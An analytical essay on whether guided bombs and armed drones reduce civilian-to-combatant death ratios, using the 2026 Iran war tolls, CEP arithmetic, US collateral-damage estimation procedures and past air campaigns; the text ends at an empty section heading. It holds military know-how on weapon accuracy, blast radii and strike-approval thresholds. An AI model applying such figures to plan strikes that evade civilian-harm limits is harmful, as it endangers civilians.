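# Do precision and remote weapons change civilian casualty ratios?

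## The claim, the weapons and how the ratio is counted

A guided weapon, or precision-guided munition, is a bomb, missile or shell that steers itself to its aim point or that an operator steers there. An unguided bomb can't be steered after release. Engineers rate accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of the weapons land. The operator of a remote weapon stays out of the target's reach. The main example is the armed drone, whose crew may sit on another continent. Armed forces have recently added decision-support systems, some of which use AI, to gather data and propose or rank targets, while a person approves the strike.

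Governments have long argued that precision and remote weapons spare civilians. In a May 2013 speech, President Barack Obama defended US drone strikes partly by arguing that conventional air power and missiles were less precise and likely to cause more civilian casualties. Officials now make a similar case for AI in targeting. The usual measure is the civilian-to-combatant ratio, the number of civilians killed for each combatant killed. People dispute both counts, and the combatant count is usually worse.

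### The share claim and the number claim

The argument that precise weapons spare civilians can mean two things. The share claim is that these weapons lower the proportion of civilians among the people they kill, and the number claim is that they kill fewer civilians.

The ratio is r = C / K, where C is the number of civilians killed and K is the number of combatants killed. The civilian share of deaths is s = C / (C + K), which equals r / (1 + r), so r = s / (1 − s). A ratio of 0.5 means one civilian killed for every two combatants, which is a share of one third. A ratio of 1 is a share of one half. When the ratio is already high, the share changes little as the ratio grows. For example, if the ratio doubles from 10 to 20, the share rises only from 91% to 95%. Both measures count only deaths, but "casualties" also includes people injured, so a casualty ratio and a death ratio for the same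 war can differ.

Since C = r × K, civilian deaths depend on how many combatants the weapon kills as well as on the ratio. Suppose an air force flies 100 strikes with unguided bombs, each killing on average one combatant and one civilian. It then switches to guided bombs, which kill on average one combatant and half a civilian per strike. If it still flies 100 strikes, civilian deaths halve. But commanders may now approve targets in crowded districts that they would have refused before, and if they fly 300 strikes, 150 civilians die. The share claim is then true because the ratio has halved, but the number claim is false because civilian deaths have risen from 100 to 150.

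The reverse can also happen if the air force uses its guided bombs sparingly, and mostly against bridges, depots and power stations, where there are few soldiers.

| Invented campaign | Strikes | Combatants killed | Civilians killed | Ratio | Civilian share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unguided bombs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Guided bombs, many more strikes | 300 | 300 | 150 | 0.5 | 33% |
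| Guided bombs, few strikes, mostly at objects | 40 | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 60% |

In the last row, civilian deaths fall by 70% but the civilian share of deaths rises. A bomb that wrecks an empty barracks may help the attacker a lot, but it adds nothing to K. So the ratio is a poor guide to whether a strike was worth the harm it caused, and it makes campaigns against buildings look worse than campaigns against people.

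The two claims also need different evidence. Testing the number claim doesn't require a count of dead combatants, but it does require a judgment about whether commanders without the weapon would have hit the same targets with worse bombs, hit fewer of them, or not attacked. The share claim depends less on that judgment, but testing it requires an accurate count of dead combatants.

### Who counts as a civilian

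Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to the armed forces of a party to the conflict, and in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting. For the purpose of a ratio, a combatant is a member of a state's armed forces or a fighter in an organised armed group. These definitions leave much open to interpretation, and the people who count the dead apply them differently.

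Sorting by membership counts the dead as combatants if they were on an armed force's rolls, so an off-duty sergeant who dies asleep at home is a combatant. This works fairly well for a regular army, which has uniforms, service records and military funerals. Police officers, part-time militia and defence ministry staff are harder to place.

Sorting by function means classifying each person killed by what they did. In its 2009 guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross counts someone as a member of a non-state armed group only if that person has a "continuous combat function", so a group's financier or recruiter normally remains a civilian. Sorting by function matches what people care about more closely than sorting by membership does, but it requires far more information about each person killed, which outside observers rarely have.

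The crudest rule goes by sex, age and place: a man of fighting age who dies near a target counts as a fighter. Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in the *New York Times* in May 2012 that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age men in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence gathered after their deaths cleared them. In 2016 the office of the US Director of National Intelligence denied that it treated all such men as combatants. The choice of rule can greatly change the ratio for the same strike. Suppose a missile hits a house and kills a militia commander, two women, a child and the commander's three adult brothers, who have nothing to do with the militia. Counting by function gives six civilians and one combatant, a ratio of 6. Counting by sex, age and place gives three civilians and four combatants, a ratio of 0.75, which is one-eighth as high.

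### How the dead get counted

Casualty recorders build a toll incident by incident from reports, names, images and testimony. Airwars, a London-based group, is one of the better known. According to its *Methodology note*, it uses the same general method for every conflict it monitors, and reviewers have found that this method conforms closely to the casualty-recording standards set by the organisation Every Casualty. Researchers give each strike a code, record its location and a range for the number of deaths, and reopen the entry when new evidence comes in.

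Casualty counts differ for the strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. Airwars' *USIR260228a* (2026), which Airwars was still updating in October, gives at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. *Civilian Casualties and Housing Damage in Iran*, a compilation by the National Iranian American Council (NIAC), an advocacy group in Washington, gives 156 dead, 120 of them pupils, a toll that the local prosecutor confirmed. Hengaw, a Kurdish human rights group based in Norway, had confirmed the identities of 48 pupils by early April and contrasted that number with the official 120. The two figures may be compatible, because the 120 is a death toll, while the 48 counts only confirmed names, which is a minimum that usually grows.

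Others can check the evidence behind casualty recording, which is its great strength. But its totals are minimums because it misses strikes that nobody reports, and it works worst where a government cuts the internet or arrests people for talking.

Official assessments come from one of the warring sides. An attacking military has strike logs, aim points and video, but it also has an interest in a low number. Later visits to strike sites have revealed many deaths missing from official US counts. Few militaries publish much of this material. In March 2025, the Dutch defence ministry released its largest review of civilian harm allegations from the war against Islamic State, and Airwars described the transparency as unprecedented. The state under attack has hospital, morgue and civil registry records, but it usually has an interest in a high count of civilian deaths.

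In a household survey, researchers pick a random sample of households, ask each who lived there when the war began, who has died since and how, and then scale the answers up to the whole population. They can estimate excess deaths by subtracting the deaths expected without the war. Surveys pick up deaths that no news outlet or hospital reported, and their estimates come with a margin of error. They miss households in which everyone died, unless neighbours or relatives report them. Few parents will tell an interviewer that their son was a fighter, so surveys are much better at estimating C + K than at estimating C and K separately.

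### The first 40 days of the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire took hold on 8 April. Several organizations counted the deaths over those 40 days, and their results differ enough to make a good test of how much we can conclude from a casualty ratio.

HRANA is the news agency of Human Rights Activists in Iran, a group based in the United States. By the evening of 7 April, HRANA's *Day 39 of U.S. and Israeli Attacks on Iran* (2026) had 1,701 civilian deaths, 1,221 military deaths and 714 deaths of people whose status HRANA could not establish. That makes 3,636 in all. Hengaw's *At least 7,650 killed in 40 days of war, including 1,030 civilians* (2026), published the next day, has 1,030 civilians and 6,620 military personnel. A third count comes from Iran's Foundation of Martyrs and Veterans Affairs, the state body that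 looks after the families of the war dead. In late April its officials gave a total of 3,468, with 1,460 civilians and 2,008 military, in figures that the Bangladeshi news agency UNB carried. (They described the civilians as around 45% of the dead. The numbers work out at 42%.)

HRANA left 714 deaths unclassified, so the ratio of civilian to military deaths has a range. It is 1,701 / (1,221 + 714) if all 714 were military and (1,701 + 714) / 1,221 if all were civilian.

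| Count, 28 February to 7 or 8 April 2026 | Civilians | Combatants | Ratio | Civilian share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRANA, unclassified left out | 1,701 | 1,221 | 1.39 | 58.2% |
| HRANA, unclassified all military | 1,701 | 1,935 | 0.88 | 46.8% |
| HRANA, unclassified all civilian | 2,415 | 1,221 | 1.98 | 66.4% |
| Iranian state foundation, via UNB | 1,460 | 2,008 | 0.73 | 42.1% |
| Hengaw | 1,030 | 6,620 | 0.16 | 13.5% |

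HRANA's figures, excluding unclassified deaths, give 1.39 civilians killed for every soldier. Hengaw's give 0.16, or about one civilian for every six soldiers. The first ratio is about nine times the second, mostly because the two groups' counts of dead soldiers differ. Hengaw counts 5.4 times as many dead soldiers as HRANA, while HRANA counts 1.65 times as many dead civilians as Hengaw.

HRANA believes that military deaths were significantly higher than its figure, because the subject is sensitive and neither rights groups nor journalists can get near places where troops are. It says the military deaths it has recorded are largely those of senior officers and of personnel who died in urban areas. The daily figures support this. Between 31 March and 7 April, HRANA's civilian count rose by 103 and its military count by nine. On 7 April the places hit included a division's barracks in Isfahan,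 an air base in Dezful and a garrison in Najafabad, but HRANA received no reports of military deaths.

Some of those bases may have been nearly empty. ACLED, a conflict-data organisation that logged the first month of the war, found that Iranian forces had often left police posts, small militia offices and county governors' offices before the strikes hit them. It also found that the authorities had reportedly come to rely more on civilian buildings, such as sports complexes, for shelter. This could account for a few quiet days but hardly for the whole gap, and HRANA does not suggest that it does.

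Hengaw's military figure has the opposite weakness. It rests on what the group calls field documentation, and Hengaw does not explain in its report what evidence it needs to confirm a soldier's death. HRANA requires at least two independent sources for anything it includes. NIAC attributes Hengaw's higher total to deeper documentation of military deaths, particularly in the Kurdish provinces, where the group has strong networks. That explains only part of the gap. Hengaw counts 1,630 military and security deaths in the four western provinces of Ilam, Kermanshah, Kurdistan and West Azerbaijan, and 4,990 in the rest of the country, which is still four times HRANA's national figure.

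Part of the difference may come from definitions. Hengaw's list of military and governmental targets includes police stations, courts and intelligence offices, and for the western provinces it adds "security personnel" to the military dead. Counting a police clerk or a court guard as a civilian would give a higher ratio for the same deaths. ACLED's map suggests that such cases were common, since damage to civilians clustered around strikes on military, security and state-linked sites. Just under 100 incidents involved blast from attacks on security or government sites in dense neighbourhoods, and nearly 50 were assassinations in residential buildings, which killed officials and scientists along with their families and neighbours. In such places it is hardest to tell afterwards who was a civilian, so HRANA keeps the status of people who died near military targets under review.

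The state's own offices disagree as well. According to NIAC, a United Nations update cited the health ministry's figure of 2,362 civilian deaths as of 7 April, some 900 more than the foundation's 1,460. Subtracting the ministry's figure from the foundation's total of 3,468 would leave 1,106 combatants and a ratio of 2.1 civilians per combatant, compared with 0.73 using the foundation's own split. The two offices may not have meant the same thing by "civilian". In Bernama's *Iran Says Civilians Account For 45 Pct Of US-Israel War Deaths* (2026), the foundation's adviser describes the civilian dead as people who were not at military sites when the attacks came. If the foundation used that test, it would have counted a colonel killed in his flat as a civilian, but not a cook killed in a barracks.

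HRANA also logs official statements that it does not add to its own count. In one, the head of Tehran's provincial emergency services said that 87% of the more than 8,600 injured people were ordinary civilians, as were all of the more than 700 dead. It would be strange if strikes that wounded around 1,100 people who were not ordinary civilians had killed none.

Later figures have not settled the matter. In May, HRANA's parent group reviewed the same 40 days in *Between Missiles and Repression*, which repeats the April totals and describes them as documented minimums. The one change is the number of children among the dead, which rose from at least 254 to 307. The civilian total stayed the same, so the group had probably established the ages of people it had already counted. Hengaw called its 8 April report its final one on the 40 days, and NIAC's compilation, which draws on material from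 May, still uses Hengaw's totals.

The official toll has risen. Arab News reported a figure of 3,375 from Iran's forensic medicine organisation on 12 April and the foundation's figure of 3,468 some days later. By 22 June a judiciary spokesman was giving 3,519, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD ve İsrail’in İran’a saldırılarında 3 bin 519 kişinin hayatını kaybettiği açıklandı* (2026). In November an Iranian official said nearly 7,200 had been killed, according to Press TV's *623 children among nearly 7,200 killed in US-Israeli attacks on Iran* (2026).

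That last figure does not belong in the table because it covers two wars, the twelve-day one of June 2025 and the one that began in February 2026, and because US strikes on Iran resumed after the April ceasefire. AlaaElDin and Singh (2026), in *Iran war escalation raises concern over civilian death toll*, reported 18 deaths from one night of strikes in September, four of them at a wedding. Still, the figure is more than double the June toll, and the 2025 war was short and, by NIAC's estimate, did about a fifteenth of the damage. Either many people have died since April or the state has begun to acknowledge deaths it had left out of its count for the 40 days. If those omitted deaths are part of the explanation, Hengaw's total will look less extreme than it did in the spring.

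On the evidence so far, the true ratio for the 40 days is probably well below HRANA's 1.39, because HRANA thinks its combatant count is too low. It is probably also above Hengaw's 0.16, because Hengaw has the lowest civilian count. Dividing HRANA's 1,701 civilians by Hengaw's 6,620 combatants gives 0.26, though this is rough because the two groups may have classified some of the same people differently. A range of about 0.25 to 0.9 seems fair, which is a civilian share of between a fifth and nearly a half.

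### Why the combatant count is the weaker half

Iran is an unusually closed country, but civilian deaths are commonly easier to document than military deaths in other wars too. Civilians tend to die where other civilians can see. Neighbours dig them out, ambulance crews and hospitals log them, and relatives post their photographs. Soldiers die on bases, and their commanders decide what to release. Hengaw accuses Iran's security institutions of systematically concealing their losses, and most armies at war have reason to do the same, since the enemy could learn from the numbers what its strikes had achieved. People can also risk arrest for sharing information. HRANA's parent group documented at least 4,023 arrests during the war on accusations that included espionage and sharing information about the conflict, while national internet connectivity fell to about 1% of normal.

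Even without an internet blackout, a military can miscount its own dead. The Pentagon lowered its figures for US personnel killed and wounded in the Iran war, according to RFE/RL's *Pentagon Revises Casualty Figures, Sparking Transparency Debate*. In the other direction, Turse (2026) reported in *Pentagon Finally Counts an Iran War Death* that the US military did not acknowledge Major Sorffly Davius's death in March until October, after months of questions from Turse's news outlet. The Pentagon had these people's names, units and next of kin on file. An attacker that counts enemy dead from video, or infers them from the number of men it believed were in a building, has much less information. It also has a motive to overstate that number, because more dead fighters make a strike look more successful and its ratio look better.

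Errors in K directly distort the ratio. If a recorder counts all of the dead civilians but only half of the dead combatants, the ratio will be double its true value.

A biased count can still be used to compare weapons if the bias stays the same. Suppose a recorder finds every civilian death but only one combatant death in five, in two campaigns fought with different weapons. Both ratios are five times too high, but the comparison between them is still right. The comparison becomes unreliable if the bias changes, as it seems to have done within weeks in Iran. HRANA's figures give a ratio of 1.3 up to 31 March and about 11 for the week after. Taken at face value, they imply that the number of civilians killed per soldier in the air campaign suddenly rose nearly ninefold.

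ACLED cites an earlier Hengaw report, of 20 March, that counted 5,900 dead in 21 days, 595 of them civilians. That is a ratio of 0.11 for the first three weeks, and subtracting those counts from Hengaw's final totals gives 0.33 for the rest of the war. HRANA's ratio rises too, so there may have been a real change, perhaps because troops had left their bases by then. Some of the civilians Hengaw added later may also have died in the first three weeks. But the size of the rise depends on the source. It is threefold in Hengaw's figures and ninefold in HRANA's, and HRANA's larger rise comes from a week of heavy strikes in which it recorded nine military deaths.

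## What precision changes in a strike and what it leaves alone

When casualty counts are as uncertain as those from Iran, researchers could miss a real effect of better weapons or mistake a counting error for one. So it helps to work out beforehand which part of a strike a better weapon improves and how much that could change the ratio.

Schmitt (2005), in *Precision attack and international humanitarian law*, distinguishes accuracy from precision, which most people use interchangeably. Accuracy is how close a weapon lands to its aim point. Precision, in the US military definition he uses, covers finding a target, identifying it, hitting it in time and judging whether it needs hitting again. A guidance kit makes a bomb more accurate, but the other steps depend on intelligence, cameras and the people who interpret them.

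### A strike, step by step

Imagine that an air force wants to destroy a militia's command post, which it believes is in a two-storey house on a residential street.

Commanders choose the target because destroying it serves an aim of the campaign. If they know of the house in advance, their staff can study it and plan the attack. If they discover it during an operation and the militia may soon leave, they have less time and fewer options, so Schmitt expects the attack to be less precise.

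Attackers then have to identify the target. US forces require "positive identification", meaning reasonable certainty that the object is a legitimate military target. The bomb's guidance doesn't help with this, because it steers to a laser spot or a set of coordinates regardless of who is in the house. In one of Schmitt's examples, two US attacks very accurately hit a Red Cross warehouse in Afghanistan that US forces had misidentified.

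Next, planners estimate how many civilians are in and around the house, and pick a weapon and a fuse. An aircraft releases the bomb. Afterwards, analysts examine the damage and decide whether to attack again.

Guidance directly improves only one step of a strike, hitting the aim point. It indirectly helps with two others, because planners who trust a bomb to land close to its target can choose a smaller one, and fewer misses mean fewer repeat attacks. It can't show whether a militia is in a house or whether a family is asleep upstairs.

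### How close a bomb lands

Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, gives the standard formula for the chance of a hit. It assumes that a weapon's errors follow a bell curve, centred on the target and equally wide in every direction. If σ is the standard deviation of the error, the chance of landing within a distance r of the target is 1 − exp(−r² / 2σ²). That chance is one half at r = 1.1774σ, which is therefore the CEP. Rewriting the formula in terms of the CEP gives

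P(r) = 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²)

Half the weapons therefore land within one CEP, 94% within two and 99.8% within three.

Hallion's *Precision Guided Munitions and the New Era of Warfare* gives a CEP of 400 feet (122 m) for unguided 2,000-pound bombs dropped from medium altitude in the Vietnam War. The guided counterpart is the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a tail kit that steers an otherwise unguided bomb by satellite and inertial navigation. The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Direct Attack Munition GBU-31/32/38* gives the JDAM a CEP of 5 m or less with a GPS signal and 30 m or less without one. The original specification was looser, at 42.9 feet (13 m), according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Precision*.

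| Bomb | CEP | Lands within 10 m | Within 35 m | Within 100 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unguided, Vietnam War | 122 m | 0.5% | 5.6% | 37% |
| JDAM, no GPS signal | 30 m | 7.4% | 61% | over 99.9% |
| JDAM, original specification | 13 m | 33% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| JDAM, with GPS | 5 m | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At the Vietnam figure, 63% of bombs fall more than 100 m from the aim point, and in a city that usually means on something else. Hallion calculates that a 90% chance of hitting a target 60 feet by 100 feet took 176 of these bombs. One JDAM with a 5 m CEP has about a 97% chance, if it works. (In early tests about one in 20 did not.)

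Guided bombs have a smaller accuracy advantage over the best modern unguided bombing. By 1991, Hallion notes, aircraft with computerised sights could drop an unguided bomb within 30 feet (9 m) of a target from low altitude. But Iraqi anti-aircraft fire kept them at 15,000 feet or higher, where the worst-case miss was 160 feet. Much of the benefit of guidance is therefore accuracy from a height at which the crew is safe. Older figures are also uncertain. Hallion gives a CEP of 3,300 feet for the Second World War, while Air Force Magazine (2010) gives an average of 1,200 feet in 1943 and about 1,000 feet by the end of the war.

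The formula also holds only if the errors are centred on the target. Washburn uses "bias" for an error that all shots share, and one common source is a mistake about the target's location. If an analyst's coordinates for the militia house are 50 m out, bombs with a 5 m CEP will land close together about 50 m from the house.

### Blast, smaller warheads and the estimate

A bomb that hits its target exactly can still kill people nearby. According to Conetta (2017), a defence analyst and critic of the idea of precision warfare, a 500-pound bomb kills or severely damages almost everything within 20 m, and a 2,000-pound bomb does so within 35 m. Fragments travel much further. Unprotected troops in the open have an 83% chance of an incapacitating injury within 100 m of a 2,000-pound bomb, and a 55% chance between 100 m and 200 m. People indoors are safer from fragments, but a collapsing building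 can kill them. If the houses on the imagined street stand 15 m apart, a 2,000-pound bomb that hits the intended house will probably kill the neighbours too.

A smaller warhead destroys a smaller area, but it is practical only if the bomb lands close to the target. Reducing the radius of near-total destruction from 35 m to 20 m cuts the area by two thirds. Peter Lee, who studies drone crews, wrote in The Conversation in 2021 that earlier versions of the Hellfire, a laser-guided missile that drones often carry, had about 20 pounds of explosive and that newer versions have less. A 2,000-pound bomb has 945 pounds of explosive.

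Air forces don't always use the smaller bombs that precision makes possible. According to figures Schmitt cites, 5,086 of the 6,529 JDAMs that US forces dropped during the 2003 invasion of Iraq were 2,000-pound bombs. A 500-pound version came later. Conetta argues that big warheads were central to the success of guided bombing, because a bomb only had to land close enough for its blast to cover the target.

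Before a strike, planners are supposed to identify the remaining danger by estimating collateral damage. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, sets out a five-level procedure, and the Joint Chiefs still listed the current version of the instruction among their course materials in August 2026. At each level, planners draw a hazard area around the target. Its radius combines the weapon's delivery error with the reach of its warhead, so guidance affects the estimate by shrinking the area. If no civilians or protected buildings lie inside, the estimate is "low" and planners stop estimating. Otherwise, they go to the next level and add restrictions.

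The first three levels aim to keep the risk of serious or lethal wounds below 10% for a person standing in the open in summer clothes. At level 4, the fuse must set the bomb off inside the target building or below ground, so that walls or earth absorb the fragments. The Joint Chiefs admit that nobody had properly measured the danger from debris the blast throws out, although it had proved significant in combat.

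Planners estimate the number of casualties only at level 5 of the collateral damage methodology. A 2009 Joint Staff briefing, *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)*, bases the estimate on the affected area, the population density for the time of day, and a casualty factor. With invented numbers, 600 m² of flats at four people per 100 m² and a casualty factor of 0.25 give 600 × 0.04 × 0.25 = 6 casualties. The briefing describes this as "not an exact science", and planners cannot predict precisely who will be present.

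The method leaves out weapon malfunctions, delivery errors by the crew and people whose presence planners can't predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers. It also assumes that planners have correctly identified the target as military. If they have mistaken a family home for a command post, the estimate can be zero for a strike that kills everyone inside.

### Two ways to kill civilians

That suggests splitting civilian deaths in two:

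civilian deaths = deaths beside correctly chosen targets + deaths at wrongly chosen ones

Let N be the number of strikes and m the fraction of them that hit a wrong target. Each correct strike kills k combatants and b bystanders, and each wrong one kills w civilians and no combatants. Then C = N × [(1 − m) × b + m × w] and K = N × (1 − m) × k. Dividing the first by the second gives the ratio:

r = b/k + (m / (1 − m)) × (w/k)

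Guidance works on the first term. The second depends on intelligence, and a more accurate bomb leaves it much as it was. (A smaller warhead may reduce w a little, but a direct hit on an occupied house may raise it.)

The numbers in this example are invented. An air force flies 100 strikes, and 10 hit the wrong target. Each correct strike kills two combatants and two bystanders, and each wrong one kills four civilians. The air force then gets guided bombs, which cut bystander deaths from two to 0.4 per correct strike. In the third row, commanders also use these bombs for another 200 strikes that they would previously have judged too risky, and 60 of those hit the wrong target.

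| Invented campaign | Strikes (wrong targets) | Bystanders killed | Civilians killed at wrong targets | All civilians | Combatants | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unguided bombs | 100 (10) | 180 | 40 | 220 | 180 | 1.22 |
| Guided bombs, same targets | 100 (10) | 36 | 40 | 76 | 180 | 0.42 |
| Guided bombs, 200 more strikes | 300 (70) | 92 | 280 | 372 | 460 | 0.81 |

On the same targets, guidance cuts civilian deaths by almost two thirds. With the extra strikes, the civilian casualty ratio is still a third lower than at the start, but 152 more civilians die. About 97 extra strikes are enough to bring civilian deaths back to 220.

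Wrong targets account for 18% of civilian deaths in the first campaign and 75% in the last. On the original targets, the ratio can't fall below 0.22 however precise the bomb is, because 10 of every 100 strikes still hit the wrong target and together kill 40 civilians. Only better target identification can lower the ratio further.

The third row optimistically assumes that each correct strike kills as few bystanders in the riskier places as in the original ones. If those places are so crowded that each correct strike kills two bystanders again, the total is 596 civilians and the ratio is 1.30, worse than with unguided bombs. The outcome depends mostly on how many strikes commanders add and how well they know the new targets. Records of real strikes, discussed later, give some idea of how often strikes hit the wrong target.

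### Why commanders might strike more

The simplest reason to expect extra strikes comes from the approval rules. Suppose a strike needs higher approval if planners expect more than a set number of civilian casualties. The expected number is roughly the hazard area times the population density times the casualty factor. If the area shrinks to a third, as in the move from a 2,000-pound to a 500-pound bomb, commanders can hit places three times as crowded without needing higher approval, so the same rule allows many more targets.

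During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, strikes expected to cause more than 30 civilian casualties needed the US defence secretary's approval. Schmitt, who is broadly sympathetic to precision attack, thinks accurate weapons allow attacks on urban and dual-use targets that were previously off limits. Such attacks seldom spare civilians entirely, so he expects "a net increase in potential harm to the civilian population". But he adds that a more efficient campaign may need fewer strikes and end sooner. Conetta describes this widening of targets as air forces "spending down" their improved safety. Defense Daily quoted a related argument for better estimation models, that correcting overestimates would give commanders more freedom of action, though correcting underestimates would give them less.

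Hallion, an advocate of guided weapons, writes that coalition leaders became comfortable with attacks deep inside major cities before the 1991 Gulf War, once briefers had persuaded them that the promised accuracy was real. Cruise missiles and laser-guided bombs hit Baghdad on the first night. Later, a precise attack on the Al Firdos bunker, which the coalition took for a command post, killed several hundred people sheltering there. The outcry stopped the strategic bombing of Baghdad for ten days, so public reaction can limit the extra strikes that confidence in accuracy encourages, at least for a while.

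The second reason is moral hazard, the insurance term for taking more risks when someone else bears the cost. Sarah Kreps and Paul Lushenko applied it to drones in Good Authority in 2021. A drone strike puts no pilot in danger, so leaders can attack on weaker information and face few consequences for a mistake, while the people on the ground bear the risk. In Cato Unbound's *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (2012), the peace scholar David Cortright argued more broadly that cheap and safe weapons let leaders consider force where they otherwise could not.

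The claim that drones cause more wars is separate from the claim that they loosen the choice of targets within a war. John Kaag and Kreps made the second claim in 2012, in a passage that Foreign Policy In Focus quoted in *As Drones Grown More Precise Their Targets Become Increasingly Vague*. They pointed out that weapons had become exact while categories such as "terrorist" and "contingent threat" remained vague, and they feared that accuracy would make officials careless about whom they put in those categories. In the model, such carelessness would raise m.

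The evidence that drones lower the threshold for conflict is thin, and Kreps and Lushenko accept that nobody can prove it. Their main figures come from 2011 to 2013, when US forces tried to capture high-profile terrorists three times and carried out 200 drone strikes, although officials said they preferred capture. Moral hazard would produce that pattern, but so would a shortage of suspects whom US troops could reach.

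In *Drones, counterfactuals, and equilibria*, Ord (2014), a philosopher at Oxford, accepts the argument that drones make war easier to wage, but he sees limits to it. Any technology that saves soldiers' lives, including battlefield medicine, has the same effect for the side that has it. The lives that drones save on the attacking side also count, some wars may be worth fighting, and the advantage may fade once other countries have drones. He concludes that drones do a hidden moral harm of unknown size.

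A third reason is the time drones spend overhead. Predator and Reaper drones spent 800% longer in the air in 2015 than in 2005, according to Providence (2016), a US magazine. Crews who watch a district for weeks will see more suspicious behaviour than a pilot who passes over once, and some of it will lead to strikes that no one would otherwise have considered.

### The case that drones replaced something worse

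Longer watching also lets a crew delay a strike until the target leaves a crowded market, or call it off when a child appears. *RPA Ethics*, in Small Wars Journal, defends drones mainly on these grounds, crediting long hovering time and good cameras with reducing collateral damage. It argues from the technology alone and acknowledges that true casualty figures were not available. Cameras can still miss people. Sewall (2016), in *Chasing Success*, reports a US Air Force analysis of strikes in Afghanistan in which attacks on buildings had a considerably higher percentage of civilian casualties, presumably because crews can't see who is under a roof.

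A weapon's effect on civilians depends on what would have happened without it. Brookings' *Drones Are a Challenge and an Opportunity* responded to Cortright that he was objecting to weapons because they keep troops safer and hit the enemy more precisely. Cortright called this a misreading, saying he worried about weaker restraint on going to war. Ord argues more specifically that drones may well spare civilians if they replace bombers, whose crews fly higher and see less, but may put more civilians at risk if they replace soldiers or police on the ground, who can look a suspect in the face.

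He adds that some evidence from Pakistan points the other way on ground forces. By Avery Plaw's figures for 2004 to 2010, drones killed 17 intended targets for each civilian, while Pakistan's special forces killed four and its army killed three. Those are civilian-to-target ratios of 0.06, 0.25 and 0.33. But they depend on who counted as a target. Plaw's figures imply that civilians were about one in 18 of the people killed by drone strikes in Pakistan, while another count that Ord cites, with data to 2014, puts them at roughly a sixth to a quarter.

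In the invented campaign, this reply concerns the 200 extra strikes. If they replaced artillery fire or house-to-house fighting that would have killed 500 civilians, the total toll fell. If the alternative was to leave those targets alone, it rose. Dunlap (2016), in *The Moral Hazard of Inaction in War*, complains that US policy on drone strikes included no formal estimate of the civilian casualties likely if a strike did not go ahead. The complaint is fair, but such an estimate would be even less reliable than a collateral damage estimate, and the people who want to strike would usually be the ones making it.

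Sewall objects on different grounds to the idea that technology drives the number of strikes. In the Air Force analysis, air strikes in Afghanistan rose and fell with ground operations, and civilian casualties rose with both, because troops fighting the enemy were calling for help. But Sewall also argues that the Air Force worked to reduce civilian harm largely to keep air power usable and preserve its own freedom of action. Reducing harm for that reason makes each strike safer and also helps the strikes continue.

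### When civilians are the target

Both halves of the model assume that the attacker is trying to hit combatants. Bales and Mutschler argue in *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point* that guided weapons also make it easy to attack what civilians need to live. Their main case is the Saudi-led air war against the Houthi movement in Yemen, in which Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates launched more than 25,000 air raids between 2015 and 2022. According to the Yemen Data Project, over a third hit civilian sites, including farms, markets, fishing boats, hospitals and waterworks. The project could not identify the target of another 39%, so more than half of the raids with an identifiable target hit civilian sites.

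The economic part of the argument is persuasive. A well or a small bridge is hard to hit and worth little to an attacker, so Saudi and Emirati commanders would have thought it wasteful to carpet-bomb one with unguided bombs. Guided bombs make such targets affordable to attack.

It is harder to establish that the coalition hit civilian sites on purpose. Bales and Mutschler infer it from the pattern of targets and because the raids on civilian sites fell only in Houthi-held western Yemen. But that is also where the enemy was, and poor intelligence could explain some of the raids. Their comparison with Syria is stronger evidence. Saudi and Emirati aircraft there relied on American intelligence and followed American targeting rules, and their strikes kept more closely to military targets. The raids on civilians in Yemen also declined for a time after the murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi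 brought more foreign scrutiny, and rose again when UN monitoring weakened. The enemy in Syria was different, but the same two air forces behaved differently under different supervision, and that is hard to explain by bad intelligence alone.

The ratio also omits the slower harm from such strikes. If people die of cholera because a bomb destroyed their well, researchers normally count those deaths in neither C nor K, and would find them only by estimating excess deaths.

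## Air wars compared as guided bombs became the norm

In the 1991 Gulf War, about one in 15 of the bombs and missiles that US aircraft used was guided. In the war against Islamic State a quarter of a century later, nearly all were. If accuracy were the main influence on the civilian-to-combatant ratio, the ratio should have fallen steadily between the two wars.

| Campaign | Munitions | Guided share | Civilians killed | Combatants killed | Civilian deaths per 1,000 munitions | Ratio |
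| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq 1991 | 227,000 | 6.5% | over 3,500 | 20,000–26,000 | 15 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Kosovo 1999 | about 28,000 | about a third | about 500 | about 1,000 | 18 | 0.5 |
| Afghanistan 2001–02 | over 12,000 | about 60% | about 430–1,000 | about 3,000 (inferred) | 36–83 | 0.14–0.33 |
| Iraq 2003 | 29,199 | 68% | 3,200–4,300 | 7,600–10,800 | 110–147 | 0.30–0.57 |
| Iraq and Syria 2014–19 | about 119,000 | nearly all | 8,000–13,000 | 60,000–70,000 (US claim) | 67–109 | 0.11–0.22 |
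| Yemen 2025 | unknown (over 1,000 strikes) | unknown | at least 224 | unknown | unknown (up to 224 per 1,000 strikes) | unknown |

Civilian casualty ratios did not fall as guided bombs became the norm. The two lowest ratios come from the campaigns with the smallest and largest shares of guided bombs, and both rely on doubtful counts of dead fighters.

Other entries are weak too. The Kosovo figure for combatants comes from a Wikipedia article, *Operation Allied Force*. For Afghanistan, Project on Defense Alternatives' *Strange Victory* gives more than 10,000 enemy troops killed or captured, without separating the two. Press reports in December 2001 put the number of prisoners at about 7,000, which leaves roughly 3,000 dead, many of them killed by Afghan militias on the ground. The tolls for the two Iraq wars include people killed by ground troops, so the deaths per 1,000 munitions overstate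 how many people the bombs killed, especially in 2003.

### Kosovo and Afghanistan

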